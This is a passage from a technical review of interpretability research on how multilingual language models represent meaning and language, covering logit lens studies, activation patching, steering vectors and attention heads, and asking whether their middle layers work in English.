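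Norwegian and the Balkan languages are not closely related, and Ruiz Wilson does not print the tokens for neuron 2088. They might include complete words from both groups, and the neuron may then combine two language directions. They might also be short fragments common to the spelling of both. The Bantu neuron's tokens might likewise be shared fragments, because related languages have many prefixes in common. The method shows that the promoted tokens are typical of certain languages but does not check whether they differ in meaning, so a list of Norwegian words for weather would have the same profile as a general Norwegian direction.

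A language profile can also fail to show what a neuron does. Neuron 2865 most strongly lowers the scores of hyphens, commas, question marks and other punctuation, but its almost even spread across languages might suggest a random list or a shared concept.

The thesis uses only the model's weights, and its formula omits the final normalisation step, so it does not show how much these neurons affect actual translations. NLLB-200 also receives a tag naming the target language, whereas an ordinary language model has to infer the language from the prompt.

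*Neural FOXP2* (2026) lists the Hindi and Spanish tokens most closely associated with what it calls language neurons. These neurons are features from a trained autoencoder, so one with a clearly Spanish token list does not necessarily correspond to any single value vector.

### How meaning and language could combine

If value vectors for meaning and for language both exist, the model can produce the right word by adding them. Suppose a vocabulary has words for three meanings in three languages, all equally likely at first. One group of neurons adds 3 to the scores of "dog", "perro" and "Hund", which multiplies their unnormalised probabilities by $e^3$, or about 20. Each now has a probability of 30%. A second group adds 3 to all three Spanish words. Only "perro" benefits from both groups, and its probability becomes

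$$p(\text{perro}) = \frac{e^3}{e^3+2}\cdot\frac{e^3}{e^3+2} \approx 0.83$$

The first fraction is the probability that the word means "dog", and the second is the probability that it is Spanish. The model could write "Hund" with the same probability by replacing the Spanish neurons with German ones, and would not need a separate neuron for each word. This separation of meaning from language also explains why activating concept neurons alone may not produce words in the language in which researchers found those neurons.

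This account predicts that interfering with one group will leave the other's contribution intact. The Everest answer fits, since the model stayed on the subject but lost control of the language. Llama 2's translations also fit, since changing the language neurons changed the language of a sentence about Machu Picchu but preserved most of its content. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues could swap either the meaning or the language, although they used transcoder features.

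Arora and colleagues found a comparable division among individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, though only within English. When the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, one group of neurons represents Texas and another promotes capital cities. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state. Separate feed-forward neurons can therefore jointly determine a single word, and the account proposes that meaning and language combine in the same way.

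Models probably do more than add value vectors that promote a language to those that promote a meaning. Claude's feature for "large" in Romance languages combines a meaning with a group of languages, and a later neuron could respond to "dog" and "Spanish" together and promote only "perro". Lasnier and colleagues found that attention heads also help set the output language in Gemma. None of these studies multiplies both kinds of value vector by the unembedding matrix in the same model, so they do not show how much of the final choice comes from adding the two and how much from neurons that promote a particular word in a particular language.

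## Whether the shared representation is English

Even if separate neurons supply meaning and language, the neurons for meaning might just promote English words, which later layers translate. The argument for this view has two premises and a conclusion:

1. In the middle layers, the residual stream projects to English tokens even when the input and output are in other languages.
2. A state that projects to English tokens represents English words.
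3. Therefore, the feed-forward layers in that part of the model work on English words.

There is good evidence that the middle-layer states of models trained mainly on English project to English tokens. It is much less clear that this makes the states themselves English. Drawing a conclusion about feed-forward outputs also requires another step, because attention layers write to the residual stream too.

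### English tokens in the middle layers

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to three sizes of Llama 2, whose training text is 89.7% English, 0.17% German and 0.13% Chinese. The models had to translate a word after seeing four examples, repeat a word, or fill in a missing word in a sentence. For the Chinese tests, the researchers chose 139 words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English, so they could read the probability of each version directly at every layer. They repeated the tests in German, French and Russian, leaving out words that begin with the same token as their English equivalents.

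When Llama 2 translated French "fleur" into Chinese "花", the middle layers projected to "flower". This was typical of the translation and missing-word tasks. Neither the Chinese nor the English word had any noticeable probability in the first half of the model. The English word's probability then rose sharply, and the Chinese word's overtook it only near the end. The table shows these three phases in the largest model, which has 80 layers.

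| Layers | Uncertainty about the next token | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | About 20% | None |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises to 30% | Chinese |

An entropy of 1 to 2 bits is equivalent to choosing among two to four equally likely tokens, while complete uncertainty over Llama 2's 32,000 tokens would be about 15 bits. The middle layers therefore project to a definite word, which is usually English.

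The exception was the task of repeating a Chinese word, where the probability of the Chinese token rose at least as early as that of the English one. All the Chinese test words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. Wendler and colleagues suggest this may explain the difference. If so, part of the English phase in other languages reflects the vocabulary, which has a single token for "flower" but none for many Russian words, so the logit lens cannot show those words whole.

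In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) found a similar pattern in longer texts. They had four larger models write sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit lens. As Llama 3.1 70B wrote in French about a boat on a calm lake, its middle layers projected to "water", "lake" and "sun", but not to English equivalents of "du" and "le". English equivalents generally appeared more often for nouns and verbs than for grammatical words.

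For Mandarin, the share of words that passed through English was 71% in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B. Shared spelling can't explain these figures, as it might for Dutch "water". The ranking of the models partly matches their training, because Aya covers 23 languages and the study lists only English for Gemma. But the rates count only English equivalents, so they don't show how often a French or German equivalent also appeared.

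The dominant language in a model's shared representation depends on its training data. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu et al., 2025) tested several models on Wikipedia sentences. When Llama 3 processed Chinese text, its hidden states from about layer 17 to layer 31 were closer to the English translation of the next token than to the Chinese token. In Baichuan 2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, the middle-layer states were closer to Chinese tokens even when the text was English. BLOOM, whose training languages are more balanced, had no clear dominant language.

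How much English is found also depends on the method. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) compared ways of identifying the language of a state, using up to 12 models and 27 languages. On the same states, the ordinary logit lens found much more English than the tuned lens did. A third method, which groups each language's states into a cluster at every layer and finds the cluster that a new state most resembles, also favoured the languages of the task. The difference was especially clear in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1.

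This doesn't show that the logit lens is wrong. The tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output, so it may convert an English state into the Spanish word the model eventually outputs. Wendler and colleagues avoided it for this reason. The clusters may reflect any information about the text's language, even if the state also contains an English word. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the methods measure different aspects of processing. The first premise therefore holds for the logit lens in English-dominated models, but not for multilingual models in general.

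### Why a shared meaning can look English

The logit lens shows the token with the highest score, so a small advantage in score can put an English word first. Suppose a state contains a vector for dogs that gives "dog" a score of 10 and both "perro" and "Hund" a score of 8. If these are the only candidates, their probabilities are 79%, 11% and 11%. The lens shows "dog" regardless of the text's language, although the vector strongly promotes all three words.

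Suppose later layers then add 5 to the scores of all Spanish words. "Perro" now has a score of 13 and a probability of 95%. The model has added a language direction to a meaning whose vector happened to be closest to English. The lens therefore shows English first and Spanish last, as in Llama 2, although no layer has translated an English word.

Wendler and colleagues interpret their results similarly, proposing that the middle layers work in a "concept space" where English words lie closer to each concept than other languages' words do, because the model saw so much English in training. English would then be a pivot "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense". Schut and colleagues count the study as evidence for a language-independent space, while *LinguaMap* (2026) cites it as support for internal "English-thinking".

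Whether the middle layers hold an English word or an English-biased concept affects what later layers can produce. English "spring" can mean a season or a metal coil, while Spanish has "primavera" for one and "resorte" for the other. If the middle layers kept only the English word, later layers could not recover which Spanish word to use. A concept for the season could project to "spring" and still lead reliably to "primavera". Its details might still be biased toward English, since the model learned about the season mostly from English text. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) mentions another possible source of bias, that developers often build multilingual datasets by translating from English.

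The "token energy" in the table above supports the view that the state contains more than an English word. It compares the state $h$ with the unembedding rows $e_w$ of all $V$ tokens:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{V}\sum_w \cos^2(h, e_w)}{\frac{1}{V^2}\sum_{w,w'}\cos^2(e_w, e_{w'})}$$

The numerator is the average squared cosine between the state and a token, and the denominator is the same average between two tokens. A typical token vector would have an energy of about 100%. An energy of 20% means the average squared cosine is 4% of the value for a typical token. Much of the state therefore lies in directions that have little effect on token scores, and the logit lens can't read them. This part could hold context, the target language or shared meaning, but it could also hold information specific to English.

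BLOOM provides a different kind of evidence against the second premise. Wu and colleagues found that its middle layers gave English sentences and their Chinese translations similar representations, closer than those of unrelated sentences. Yet the tokens closest to these representations were mostly symbols without a clear meaning. A model can therefore share representations across languages without readable English in its middle layers, although a model trained mostly on English could still share meanings through English words.

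The states for images and code also project to English words. In some layers of LLaVA, a model that processes images as well as text, the token closest to the state for a patch of plain colour was the matching English colour word more than 20% of the time. When Llama 2 processed a comma in a list of numbers in Python code, its middle layers favoured "and" over the number that came next. It seems more natural to say that these states represent a colour or a continuing list than that they represent English words. A defender of the English view could reply that the models convert images and code into English internally, so these examples are only suggestive.

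The English projections reflect something the model uses. Wu and colleagues took 159 calls to the Python function "range" that had a single argument, the end of the range. At layer 17 of Llama 2, they added the unembedding vector for "start" and subtracted the one for "end". At the most effective intervention strength, this made the model also supply a starting value in 67% of cases. An English word's vector can therefore change the meaning of output that isn't English prose. This result fits both an English-biased concept space and a more literal use of English.

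### Changing the concept and the language separately

Stronger evidence comes from the patching experiments by Dumas and colleagues, which changed the concept and the output language separately and improved translation by averaging a concept over languages. If concept and language are independent, the state for a concept $C$ in language $\ell$ is roughly a sum, $z_C + z_\ell$, and averaging it over $k$ languages leaves the concept intact:

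$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(z_C + z_{\ell_i}) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

If each language had its own entangled representation, the model would need a separate mechanism for translating in each direction between every pair of languages, or 90 mechanisms for ten languages. Averaging over different prompts in the same two languages did not improve translation, so the benefit of averaging across languages came from combining languages rather than from having more examples.

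Dumas and colleagues also inserted the averages into a prompt that asks for a definition. Llama 2 then described the concept about as well as it did when given the word itself, judging by similarity to reference definitions. The words they tested were simple and easy to picture, and did not include concepts closely tied to one language, such as German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

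These results count strongly against separate representations for each language, but they don't rule out English as the shared one. If the model first converted German "Buch", Spanish "libro" and Russian "книга" into English "book", the experiment would be averaging three copies of "book", which would also work well. The model also wouldn't need a separate mechanism for every pair of languages. The source prompts in the averaging experiment contained no English, but the model could still have converted their words into English internally.

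Körner and colleagues made a more informative comparison in EuroLLM-1.7B. They patched in concepts taken either from an average over language pairs that excluded English or from a prompt in which the model copied an English word. If the shared representation were the English word, the English prompt should work best. It did work better early in training when the model was translating into English, but when the output was Chinese or Russian, the average without English worked as well or better throughout training.

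The comparison isn't perfectly balanced, because the average could combine up to 42 language pairs while the English source was a single copying task. Averaging over languages can also remove ambiguity, as it did for "avocat". But this advantage would be hard to explain if the model had first turned every source word into the same ambiguous English word. The result is moderate evidence for a shared meaning that doesn't depend on English, at least for nouns in a small European model.

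EuroLLM's shared representations appeared early in training, and representations specific to English did not clearly develop first. But patching improved translation into English more than into Chinese, and into Chinese more than into Russian, and it worked less well for rare words. In the last 10% of training, which included translations between many languages instead of mainly to and from English, the model produced the exact expected word more often. These differences suggest that the representation is shared but connected more strongly to some languages than to others.

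Schut and colleagues defend the English view with another intervention, steering vectors. To make text more about love, for example, they subtract the model's state for "hate" from its state for "love" and add the difference to the model's state as it writes. Vectors made from English text were the most effective at introducing a topic, even when the model wrote in another language. They argue that if the representation were universal, vectors from all languages should work about equally well.

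The experiment shows an advantage for English, but it does not show whether the shared concept is an English word or a language-independent concept that the model estimates better from English text. A model trained mostly on English may represent an English sentence more accurately than its Dutch translation, so the English vector would contain more of the concept and less noise.

Wu and colleagues obtained less favourable results for English when they steered the sentiment of Llama 3's writing. For Spanish text, vectors from Spanish words changed the sentiment more in both directions than vectors from English words did. For Chinese text, the English vector meant to make the writing more positive raised the average score only from 0.178 to 0.179, and the Chinese vector meant to do the same lowered it to 0.153. Most of the changes were no larger than the variation between repeated runs, so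 this experiment is weak evidence for either view.

Another result from Schut and colleagues supports separate components for meaning and language. They mixed the states for a question about a country's capital in two languages, such as English and Dutch:

$$\alpha h_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)h_{\text{English}}$$

As $\alpha$ varied, the accuracy of the answers stayed between the accuracies for the two languages, as expected if the states share the fact and differ in language. The models tended to answer in English, though. The test was easy in one respect, because capitals such as Ottawa have the same name in several of the languages.

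### Grammatical concepts

Grammar is a useful test because some grammatical distinctions have no corresponding English word. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied the residual stream in the middle layer of Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. They split it into features with sparse autoencoders and trained simple classifiers to detect properties such as number, tense and gender in up to 23 languages. For each property and language, they then found the 32 features that most influenced the classifier.

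Up to half of these features were the same across languages. By comparison, different grammatical properties shared an average of 13.9% of their multilingual features. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. English marks gender mainly in a few pronouns, such as "he" and "she", so this feature is hard to describe as an English word. It could still have an English bias, for example if it also tracks whether a person is male or female.

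Removing all features shared by at least two languages reduced the classifiers' average performance in Llama 3 to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it almost as much, to 64%. The classifiers therefore relied mainly on a small set of features used across many languages.

The researchers also tested whether such features affect what the model writes. During translation between English, French, German and Turkish, they set a single feature to an unusually high or low value. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation and rarely affected the other properties they measured. But in some cases it had no effect or produced garbled text, and each concept and language needed its own adjustment.

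This is good evidence for shared grammatical concepts, but the measured amount of sharing may be too high. Brinkmann and colleagues trained the autoencoders mainly on English text, so they had less opportunity to learn features specific to other languages. This problem affects the comparison between models less, because both autoencoders had the same training text. Sharing was similar in Llama 3, which was trained mostly on English, and in Aya, which was designed for 23 languages.

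### Language identity in every layer

In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) found that information about which language the model is processing is present throughout Llama 3.2 1B. This information should be missing from the middle layers if they held only meanings. Martins and Dunn took 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament in Portuguese, Spanish and French, averaged the model's states over the tokens in each sentence, and calculated each language's centroid at every layer. At layers 1, 8 and 16, the first, middle and last of the layers they highlight, 98% to 99% of sentences were closest to the centroid of their own language.

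In another test, a classifier had to recognise about 200 languages. Its average score, out of 1, was 0.91 at the first layer and never fell below 0.88 at later layers, so the middle layers were only slightly less informative about language than the first.

The information goes beyond the spelling of the words. Martins and Dunn used sentences that are identical in Portuguese and Spanish, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" (this document will be published this week). Putting a clearly Portuguese or Spanish sentence before the ambiguous one changed the model's representation of it, even though its tokens stayed the same. Some of that change occurred in the coordinates that best distinguish the languages, especially for Portuguese.

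Martins and Dunn conclude that language remains the main factor organising these representations, although they accept that the middle layers may also contain language-independent concepts. Their first result doesn't require language to be the main factor. Suppose each sentence's state is the sum of a meaning $m$ and a language part, $\ell_{\text{es}}$ for Spanish or $\ell_{\text{pt}}$ for Portuguese, and that differences in meaning are perpendicular to differences in language. If $\bar{m}$ is the average meaning, the squared distances from a Spanish sentence to the two centroids are

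$$d_{\text{es}}^2 = \|m-\bar{m}\|^2, \qquad d_{\text{pt}}^2 = \|m-\bar{m}\|^2 + \|\ell_{\text{es}}-\ell_{\text{pt}}\|^2$$

The Spanish centroid is always closer, however small the language difference is. Suppose the meaning term is 100 and the language term is 2, so the squared distances are 100 and 102. Every sentence is closest to its own language, but language accounts for only about 0.5% of the variation. The squared distance between a sentence and its translation is 2, while two sentences in the same language with unrelated, perpendicular meanings are 200 apart. (Martins and Dunn measured the angle between vectors instead of this distance, but a small, consistent difference can have the same effect.)

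A state from which the language can be recovered must therefore contain information about language, but it can also encode a shared meaning. The middle layers of this model hold both, or at least language together with whatever else the sentence requires. In real models, the language part can be much larger than in the example, as when a sentence's state is closer to that of unrelated text in the same language than to that of its translation.

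The finding also challenges the simplest version of the English view. If the middle layers replaced a Portuguese sentence with English words and discarded the rest, a classifier could not identify it as Portuguese. The model could still hold English words along with a label for Portuguese, so the finding doesn't exclude every kind of English pivot. The classifier's success also doesn't show that the model uses the language information, some of which may remain from the input tokens. All four of the study's experiments used one small model.

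### What attention layers contribute

Most of this evidence concerns the residual stream, where the top-ranked token can differ from the tokens a feed-forward layer promotes. If "dog" scores 10 and "perro" scores 8 in the stream, a layer that adds 2 to both leaves "dog" in first place, so the logit lens still shows English even though the layer promoted both words equally. A feed-forward layer could also read a shared meaning from the stream and add only an English word.

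Attention layers can also supply the shared meaning. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified attention heads that copy whole words by meaning, which they call concept induction heads. They found these by looking for heads that help a model predict a later piece of a word before it has written the next piece. For example, one model splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". When the word is about to be repeated, such a head promotes "ax" before the model has reached the initial "w". These heads tend to focus on the end of a word, whereas ordinary copying heads focus on the next token to be copied.

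Disabling the concept induction heads impaired translation and the production of synonyms and antonyms, but left the copying of nonsense tokens intact. In Llama 2 7B, the researchers copied the outputs of the top 80 heads from a Spanish-to-Italian translation prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt for a different word. The model tended to give the word from the first prompt, but in Chinese. The outputs of these attention heads therefore carry a meaning that the model can express in another language.

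Another group, known as function vector heads, changed the language but not the concept. When Feucht and colleagues copied these heads' outputs from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, the model gave the original word in English instead of Russian. Attention can change the concept or the language separately, as patching the whole residual stream can. The results of Dumas and colleagues could therefore come largely from both groups of heads, with feed-forward layers playing a smaller part.

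*Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* examines what such heads contribute to translation. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected heads on examples of a task. Laiyk and colleagues made one each from English–French, English–German and English–Spanish word pairs, then added them to the residual stream of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Each vector came from a single language pair but raised the average rank of the correct translation in all ten languages tested, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Removing a vector's direction made translation worse in several languages but changed scores on other tasks by at most one or two percentage points.

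For the English word "password", a function vector increased the probability of Spanish "contraseña" by 21 percentage points in Llama 3.2 3B. Chinese "密码" and Czech "heslo" each gained about half a percentage point. All the translation directions compared shared six to eight of the ten most important heads behind the vectors. A word can rise thousands of places in rank and still be an unlikely choice. The vectors seem to boost some languages more than others, which may be why function vector heads could switch the output to English in the other study.

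The "password" example shows that crediting a multilingual result to one component could be misleading. The function vector is an average over many words, so it carries an instruction to translate rather than the meaning of "password". That meaning must already be in the residual stream, and later layers combine the two to promote words in several languages. Similarly, concept induction heads copy a meaning that earlier layers have assembled at the end of a word, and feed-forward layers may have done much of the assembling. Experiments on transfer neurons and FFN Lens isolate feed-forward neurons, but they do not show which words those neurons' value vectors promote across languages.
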